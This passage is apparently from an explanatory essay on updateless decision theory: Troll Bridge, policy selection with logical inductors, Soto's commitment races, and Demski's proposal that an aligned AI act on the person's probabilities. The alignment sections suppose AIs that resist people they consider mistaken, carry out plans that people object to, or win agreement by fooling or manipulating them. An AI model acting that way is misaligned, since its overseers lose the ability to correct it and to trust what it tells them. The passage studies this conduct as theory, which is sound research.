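3. If n is large enough, the prices on day f(n) respect the proof. Crossing looks worth 0 and staying looks worth 5, so the best policy is to stay.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
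5. So if there is a proof of B by day f(n), then B is true.
6. The agent can go through this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves B.
7. Once the early prices reflect this proof, the agent stays, except when it explores.

B is then true, but only because the agent believes the proof and so never crosses deliberately. In an earlier problem, an agent took $5 instead of $10 because of the same kind of loop. Exploration breaks the loop in that problem, since the agent sometimes takes the $10 and sees what it is worth. Here the troll punishes exploration, so exploring sustains the loop.

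A slower f only postpones the failure. Suppose the inductor finds the proof on day 1,000. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent may keep crossing until about problem 2^1000, but it chooses every later policy using beliefs that take the proof into account. If f stopped growing before day 1,000, the proof would never affect the agent's choices, but the agent would have to choose every later policy from the same early beliefs.

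### Does the Troll Bridge argument work?

Demski had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, did not believe it, though he said he had not thought about it carefully either. He wanted more care with "sufficiently large" and with Löb's theorem, and he suggested considering what happens when a trader who starts with 90% of the money in the inductor's market tries to get the agent to cross.

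Demski replied that in some versions of logical induction, a sentence's price jumps to $1 as soon as a proof appears. In those versions, a proof of B would immediately ruin the trader. He expected a similar result when the price only approaches $1 quickly, but he could see how the difference might block the argument and agreed that it needed checking.

The difference matters at step 3, where the agent estimates the value of crossing given that it crosses. Suppose the price of B is 99.9 cents, so there is a 0.1% chance that B is false. B is false only if the agent crosses and gets something other than 0. If the agent also gives crossing a probability of 0.1%, it may still believe it would get 10 whenever it crossed. A price of exactly $1 rules this out, but a price just below $1 does so only if crossing is probable enough.

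Demski returned to the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019), which describes the troll more generally as punishing anyone who crosses "for a dumb reason". In the original version, from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, crossing is worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and staying is worth 5. The 2019 post gives arguments about an agent that searches for proofs and about a probabilistic agent that is certain of every theorem. The probabilistic agent uses the chicken rule, so it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and the troll blows up the bridge only in that case. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. The agent refuses to cross even if the explosion is worth −0.000001, because it has become certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses.

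One reader thought refusing to cross was sane, because an agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good would have to prove its own consistency, which a consistent agent cannot do. Demski found this fairly persuasive for agents that act only on proofs, but not for an agent that can weigh risks. He compared that agent's refusal to the reasoning of a chess player who sees that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the sacrifice must be a mistake.

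One reader objected that Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent with a limited search, because such an agent can prove only finitely many things. Demski answered that a bounded version of the theorem exists, although it needs extra assumptions. Another reader noticed that the argument about the proof-searching agent applies the theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The 2017 sketch avoids this problem by supposing first that there is a proof and then that the agent crosses, and discharging both assumptions before applying the theorem.

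The 2019 post did not settle Christiano's doubt. It claims that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof, but the post omits the argument for this case. The result therefore looks solid for agents that become completely certain of whatever they prove, but less secure for an inductor that only becomes nearly certain.

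In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski still regards Troll Bridge as a real problem. He accepts that an agent that respects logic less strictly might happen to escape it, but finds this unsatisfying because tightening the agent's beliefs would bring the failure back. He prefers to separate the agent's estimate of what crossing would bring from its expectation conditional on crossing. The two should agree in situations that actually arise. But when the agent supposes at step 1 that it has proved B, its estimate for crossing could stay at 10. The agent would then cross, and the argument would fail at step 3. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that works this way.

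### Choosing the moment

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. The agent has to choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns whatever it should be updateless about. His results describe only what happens as n grows, and a slow-growing f delays all of them.

In the half-or-all game, the requirement is easy to state. Let s be the day on which the inductor learns how Omega's prediction depends on the policy, and t the day on which it learns the prediction itself. The agent gets $500 if

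s < f(n) < t

If f(n) is less than s, the agent may see no connection between its policy and the box, and so take everything. If f(n) is greater than t, the agent is already certain of the box's contents and again takes everything. If the inductor learns the prediction before it learns the connection, t is less than s, and no choice of f avoids both problems.

No single f works against every predictor, either. For any f that keeps growing, there could be an Omega that runs only to day log f(n), and the agent would know that Omega's output when it chose its policy. This may be acceptable if, as Demski conceded to Kosoy, some predictors are too weak to matter. But the choice of f determines which predictors count as too weak, and the method doesn't specify how to choose it.

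Demski concludes more generally that an agent can answer a question such as "what would have happened if the agent had taken half?" only by going back to an earlier state of belief and asking what follows from each policy there. It can't imagine putting a different agent into the problem, as an outsider can. Different earlier states give different answers, and Demski thinks none is uniquely correct, although some have most of the properties people want.

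The choice of policy is also final. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self, but he doubts that policy selection will lead to one. When Christiano asked how the method differed from the earlier proposal UDT2, Demski answered that policy selection is precisely defined and only mostly updateless, to a degree set by f.

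Richard Ngo later suggested adding another level. The agent would run the inductor to day f(f(n)) and use those beliefs to decide how its day-f(n) beliefs should choose the policy. If f is the base-2 logarithm and n = 2^1000, the agent would make the first decision on about day 10 and the second on day 1,000.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that extra levels can help in particular cases. They better protect the agent from harmful knowledge, but they also give more power to a very early and possibly foolish set of beliefs. In the half-or-all game, if day 10 comes before s, the agent may set itself a bad rule. If it comes between s and t, the agent could simply have chosen its policy on day 10. A second level is more useful to an agent that faces many kinds of problem, because the agent may be able to tell from its earliest beliefs which kinds call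 for an early decision.

Soto considers the general problem unsolvable. An agent can choose its policy too early, having learned too little, or too late, having learned too much. It could know in advance exactly what to learn only if it had already thought about everything or been lucky with its prior. Demski replied to Ngo that an AI should respect human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless might hand control to beings that people don't think exist, and one that updates too much might miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

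### Soto's trade-off between learning and commitment

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) extends the argument to agents that interact with one another. Information helps an agent respond well to its situation, but others may exploit the agent if they can predict how its action depends on that information.

His example is Chicken. A driver can plan to swerve if the other driver goes straight, and to go straight if the other swerves. This plan avoids every crash, but an opponent who foresees it goes straight and wins. A driver can prevent that by committing to go straight, but if both drivers commit, they crash. Each has a reason to commit before thinking too much about the other, since by thinking they might discover that the other has already committed. Soto quotes Demski, who calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

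Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If this decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can exploit the agent as before. If the decision doesn't depend on some of the information, the agent is being updateless about that part, and its prior may be wrong about whether this is wise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no need to avoid information. They respond to news as their past selves would have wanted, so learning it cannot put them in conflict with those selves. Soto agreed, and said he meant the choice of whether to let an action depend on the information. These two points are compatible in policy selection, where the agent runs the inductor all the way to day n and learns the prediction, but has already decided on day f(n) whether that knowledge will affect what it does.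 If its beliefs on day f(n) were poor, learning more later does not correct the decision.

Another reader proposed updating on all computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in many problems like Newcomb's. The reader accepted that it would do badly in logical muggings. It would also do badly in the half-or-all game whenever it could compute or prove Omega's output. The reader suggested that the agent could sometimes commit in advance, for example by building another agent. Soto replied that it would have to choose the commitment before it had thought much about anything. He also doubted that computations and observations are sharply distinct, and that other agents would follow the same rule.

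In a third exchange, the reader argued that extra knowledge need never make a software agent worse off, because the agent can always do what its more ignorant self would have done. Soto thought that guaranteeing this for every prior would require complete updatelessness, which is a bad idea for an agent whose early beliefs may be mistaken. But he conceded that for particular priors, perhaps including our own, much of the thinking that matters for cooperation may be safe, and some designs may work well enough in practice.

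This concession limits what the argument implies about Omega. The argument shows that no rule for choosing what to learn is best for every prior, but a good rule could still exist for a known class of predictors. Omega also has no stake in the half-or-all game and isn't trying to commit first. An agent that chooses its policy early in that game risks basing it on poor beliefs, but it doesn't risk conflict with an opponent that also committed early.

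The outcome is much less clear when both agents use policy selection. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Demski could only suggest a plausible policy, which is to cooperate slightly more often than the agent expects the other to. If both agents follow it, each keeps cooperating more in response to the other, until they nearly always cooperate. But this is not stable, since each could gain by cooperating a little less. Demski also expected the results to change dramatically if the agents used different functions f.

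Soto suggests teaching real AI systems early on about ideas that seem safe whatever the other side is like, such as safe Pareto improvements. *Math for AI safety* describes this idea, which comes from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. Suppose several people would each tell an agent to play some game as well as it can. They instead look for changes to the agents' options and incentives that leave none of these people worse off than in the original game. They can agree to such a change without predicting how the agents will play, so they do not have to learn the other side's strategy before they commit.

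## Should an AI that helps people decide from their uncertainty or its own?

Demski invented the half-or-all box to defend a claim he had made to Stuart Armstrong, who was studying how hard it is to infer human values. Demski had claimed that an AI could know exactly what a person values, pursue those values as well as it could, and still not be fully aligned with that person. Armstrong challenged him to write down examples. In each example in *Policy Alignment*, the AI adopts the person's values but keeps its own probabilities, so it may choose an action that the person expects to turn out badly. Following a conversation with Andrew Critch, Demski proposes that the AI should use the person's probabilities too.

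### The two formulas

The approach that Demski criticises is value learning, in which an AI works out a person's utility function U and maximises it using its own prior. For each body of evidence e that it might see, the AI chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₛ P_AI(s | the AI does a when it sees e) · U(s)

where s ranges over possible worlds. Under policy alignment, the AI instead maximises

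Σₛ P_person(s | the AI does a when it sees e) · U(s)

The two formulas differ only in their probabilities. The second sum is the expected utility that the person would assign to the AI's choice, so maximising it means doing what a perfectly rational person would want the AI to do. The AI has no direct access to P_person and must estimate it. Demski calls any attempt to approximate the second formula "policy alignment".

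He modelled the idea on UDT, with the person in the place of the agent's earlier self.

Demski also likes that the AI doesn't have to separate what the person believes from what they value. Choices alone do not reveal the difference. Someone who ignores the possibility that love isn't real may think it extremely unlikely, or may not care what happens if it is true. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that we can change an agent's probabilities and adjust its utilities to compensate, without changing any of its choices.

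In the table's example, which is not Demski's, an AI can either carry out a plan or do nothing. The example describes the same person in two ways.

| World | Probability, first description | Value, first description | Probability, second description | Value, second description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI acts and the plan works | 1/4 | 6 | 1/8 | 12 |
| The AI acts and the plan fails | 1/4 | −12 | 1/2 | −6 |
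| The AI does nothing | 1/2 | 3 | 3/8 | 4 |

In each row, probability times value is the same under both descriptions. Under the first, the plan has an even chance of working, so trying it is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 12 = −3, compared with 3 for doing nothing. Under the second, the chance is 1/5, so trying it is worth 1/5 × 12 − 4/5 × 6 = −2.4, compared with 4 for doing nothing. Under both, the person wants the AI to do nothing, so an AI that follows the second formula does nothing whichever description it has learned.

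A value learner combines the person's utilities with its own probabilities, so its decision can depend on which description it has learned. Suppose it assigns the plan a 70% chance of working. The plan is worth 0.6 under the first set of values, and the AI does nothing, but it is worth 6.6 under the second, and the AI carries it out.

A reader replied that beliefs and values clearly differ in the real world. For example, new information changes probabilities but not an ideal agent's utilities. This is a fair point about what the words mean, but it wouldn't help an observer who saw only choices, because the two descriptions in the table also agree about what the person would choose after learning any new fact.

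### Where the person and the AI disagree

Demski's first case is the AI with a million digits of π in memory. When Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on the parity of one of those digits and the AI loses, it refuses to pay. The person it works for knows at most a hundred digits. If they don't know the digit Omega uses, they consider odd and even equally likely and wish the AI would pay. If Omega approaches the person instead, the AI may try to stop them from taking part, as far as it can without violating their other preferences.

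One reader found it strange that someone who didn't know the digit, but was sure that the AI did, would still want the AI to pay, since someone who knew the digit would not pay. Omega gives the prize only to an AI that would pay if the digit were unfavourable. An AI that uses its knowledge would refuse in that case, so it gets nothing when the digit is favourable. For all the person knows, the digit is favourable and the AI's use of its knowledge has lost them the prize. Demski agreed that the argument works only while the person is uncertain. If the person could predict that Omega would ask for money, they would have no reason to want the AI to pay.

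In Demski's second case, the AI knows too little. Its prior is something like the Solomonoff distribution, which covers all computable worlds and favours those with short descriptions. It contains nothing specific about our world, so some strange world might have a higher prior probability than ours. The inhabitants of that world could offer to promote human values there if the AI promotes alien values here and in most other worlds. If the prior gives their world a hundred times the weight of ours, the AI will accept any bargain whose benefit there is more than a hundredth of the harm to people here. Demski doesn't think this particular bargain is likely, but he thinks it quite plausible that some odd worlds would outweigh ours. An AI using the person's probabilities would agree only if people approved of the trade.

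The third case involves no predictor. The AI's prior and the evidence so far make a plan look very good, but the person thinks it would be disastrous, and there is no time to find out who is right. If the AI in the table were 95% sure that the plan would work, it would go ahead and the person would object under either description. Demski concedes that a value learner might have set up safeguards long before, since people want a say in decisions about their future. He also suggests, more tentatively, that policy alignment could make an AI more corrigible (more willing to accept correction). A value learner that is confident enough can always resist people it considers mistaken. A policy-aligned AI might consider its plan excellent and still give way because people would want it to, although the formula doesn't guarantee that they would.

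In the half-or-all game, the AI's database contains a proof that the box holds $10, but the person has never seen the proof. If the person thinks Omega is right more than about 67% of the time, they expect more money from an AI that takes half. A policy-aligned AI therefore takes half, Omega foresees this, and the person gets $500.

### Human ignorance as a thin prior

Demski thinks policy alignment might avoid the problem of being updateless about logic. A thin prior has to leave out the proof but keep enough structure to show the consequences of policies, and a person's beliefs may do both. A person doesn't learn new theorems just because the AI computes more, and most people can follow the rules of Omega's game. People also trust calculators, so a person would want the AI to compute a digit of π before an ordinary bet on it.

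However, the protection depends on the person not knowing the relevant theorems, which the proposal does not ensure. Suppose two people own identical assistants and one of them has read the proof about Omega. That person is certain that the box holds $10 and so expects more from taking all. Their assistant takes all and gets $10, while the other person's assistant gets $500.

The AI must also leave some of the person's ignorance uncorrected. Demski's formula assumes a perfectly rational person with a definite probability function, but the usual axioms would make such a person certain of every theorem, including the one about Omega. He accepts that people's real probabilities are incoherent, and not just because of logical uncertainty, so the AI must work out which of a person's beliefs are irrational. An AI that removed all the incoherence would add the proof to the person's beliefs and lose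 $490. The AI therefore has to correct the person's confusions but not their ignorance of Omega's output, and Demski gives no rule for telling these apart.

### What if the AI knows better?

The reader who questioned the mugging case also asked about an AI that somehow knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how. The reader argued that it should surely buy the ticket, even though its owner would think this a waste of money. Demski replied that this depends on whether the owner trusts the AI's beliefs about lotteries. If the owner thinks they are well calibrated, they will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever the AI is sure of the numbers, so the AI will buy one. But the owner has no reason to want the ticket if they have good reason to think these beliefs are unreliable.

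The owner doesn't have to trust the AI very much. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million. The policy is worthwhile if the owner thinks the AI's confident picks win more than once in 500,000 draws. The formula uses the owner's estimate of how often numbers win when the AI is sure of them, which can be very different from the chance the owner would otherwise give those numbers.

In his newsletter, Shah disagreed with the post, though he thought he had probably misunderstood it. The post seemed to him to favour imitation learning, in which an AI copies what people do, over inferring their goals from their behaviour, and the two approaches give different results when the AI and the person know different things. Another reader objected that the point of a smarter assistant is to get results its owner couldn't foresee. Demski answered that a policy-aligned AI can do things nobody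 would have thought of. A manager might trust a planning program without being able to do its calculations, and so want the AI to run the program and report its answers. If the person trusts some algorithm's beliefs more than their own, the AI can use those instead.

Demski gave a similar answer to the worry that people are badly informed. An agent using UDT keeps a fixed prior but mostly acts as if it had updated. A policy-aligned AI would likewise act on much information that the person lacks, because the person would want it to. So someone who thinks that people can eventually learn almost anything should worry less about what people believe at the start. But Demski admitted that people may easily be wrong about which programs to trust.

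One reader doubted that the AI could report a surprising answer. The person might approve of "tell me the right answer" and still give a low probability to the answer the AI was about to print. For example, Marin Mersenne, who thought that 2^67 − 1 was prime, would have taken its factors for a mistake. The formula can handle this if e records that a trusted program produced the answer, because the person then judges what the AI does in that situation. But e may be a stream of data too enormous for any person to understand. Demski suggests that the AI could choose among short descriptions of policies, as in policy selection, but he isn't satisfied, since even a policy written as a program may be too complicated for a person to follow.

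The AI could try to explain its plans until the person approved of them. The reader who raised the lottery case thought this was dangerous because the AI would be aligned to something it could manipulate. In the half-or-all game, even an honest explanation does harm. Another reader preferred value learning with a safeguard, in which the AI asks the person whenever its choice differs too much from what they would want. If it asked about the box and showed them the proof, they would tell it to take all, and an Omega that foresaw this would put in $10.

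The AI also needs its own beliefs to estimate what the person believes and values, so its errors can still do damage, but only if they lead it to misjudge the person. Demski considers this less serious than the original problem, because an AI that knows people would strongly oppose a plan won't carry it out, no matter how good the plan looks to the AI.

### Is this a problem about values or about decisions?

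The reader from the lottery exchange thought Demski had shown only that a utility function is hard to optimise, even when it is known exactly. In the reader's view, an AI that leaves with $10 is bad at getting what the person values, and decision theory is the field that should work out how to do better. Demski agreed that optimising is hard but wanted to draw attention to one reason. An AI doesn't know what its actions will lead to, so it can't maximise utility directly and instead maximises expected utility under some prior. Expected utility is a proxy, and with the wrong prior it can be a bad one.

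Demski also considered an AI that had the person's true utility function and, by magic, a prior that matched the actual universe. He wrote that people would have no reason to trust such an AI and might reasonably shut it down as overconfident, unless it could show them why its prior was right. The reader agreed that this AI would not be aligned in Demski's sense, but they would be happy with it even if it couldn't explain its prior to anyone.

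The half-or-all game gives another reason to be dissatisfied with such an AI. An AI whose prior matches the actual universe is certain that the box holds $10, so it takes all. Its belief is correct, but the person gets $490 less than they could have. Accurate beliefs are therefore not enough for an AI that evaluates each action by conditioning on it. An AI that used functional decision theory could take half despite the proof, if someone could explain how it should reason as if a theorem were false. The box would then no longer be an argument for using the person's probabilities, but the disputed plan still would be.

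Demski also considers whether a value learner would turn itself into a policy-aligned AI if this served the person better. He thinks not, but he isn't sure. In the half-or-all game, the AI with the proof would refuse because it is certain that the box holds $10 whatever it does, so it expects that becoming an AI that takes half would cost the person $5.

### Is a person's prior worth preserving?

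Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", asked in the comments what a prior is supposed to be. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior. If they measure how much a person cares about each world, he might want the AI to learn his own prior. The second view resembles Benson-Tilsen's "caring measure". Dai was very confused about what his prior should be and would gladly change it if someone solved various philosophical problems, so it might contain nothing he would want an AI to adopt uncritically.

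The first of Demski's two answers was that someone who knows they are confused expects good arguments to change their mind. An AI that chooses its policy from that person's prior takes this into account, so it would behave very differently after encountering such arguments and might use a lot of its computing power to look for them.

His second answer conceded much more. He accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts UDT, "which is not entirely". He did not know how to combine UDT with the changing probabilities of logical induction. It is unclear why an AI should be bound forever by what a person believes now, just as it is unclear why an agent should be bound forever by a logical inductor's prices on a particular day. He suspected there was more to say about how far a person's prior trusts other sets of beliefs, but he didn't yet know what.

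He took up that question in *The Pointers Problem* (2021), which describes policy alignment as trying to have AIs follow policies that people expect to accomplish good things. He suggests that an AI should maximise people's values using whichever models people believe track the things they care about. For example, if your psychiatrist also had a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression, you might trust their judgement of how depressed you are more than your own. The AI's estimates should match the truth, as far as people can judge it, and not just people's own estimates, because an AI that aimed only for agreement could achieve it by fooling them.

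The newer suggestion gives the same result as the 2018 formula in the lottery case, but apparently not in the half-or-all game. A person who trusts mathematics would agree that a database containing the proof tracks the contents of the box perfectly, so an AI that used the most accurate model would take all and get $10. Under the 2018 formula, the person can consider the database completely reliable and still want the AI to disregard it, because they expect Omega to put more money in the box for an AI that disregards it.

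By then Demski had also become less sure of UDT. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation with philosophers from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he says that a basic problem with the theory is which prior to use, and how much information to leave out of it. He considers it reasonable to think that updatelessness is "doomed" and that agents need some other way to end up paying in counterfactual mugging, and says he has sometimes thought so himself. To judge roughly how strongly his decision is correlated with other people's, he asks how the correlation changes if he forgets some of what he knows. It usually becomes much stronger, as it does for an AI that forgets the proof about Omega.

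He also asks whether realistic embedded agents have a prior at all, or only a series of partly coherent states of belief. If people, who are also embedded agents, have only such a series, P_person is not a single function, and the designer has to choose which of the person's states the AI should use. For the half-or-all game, that state would have to be one in which the person understood how Omega responds to the AI but had not yet seen the proof.
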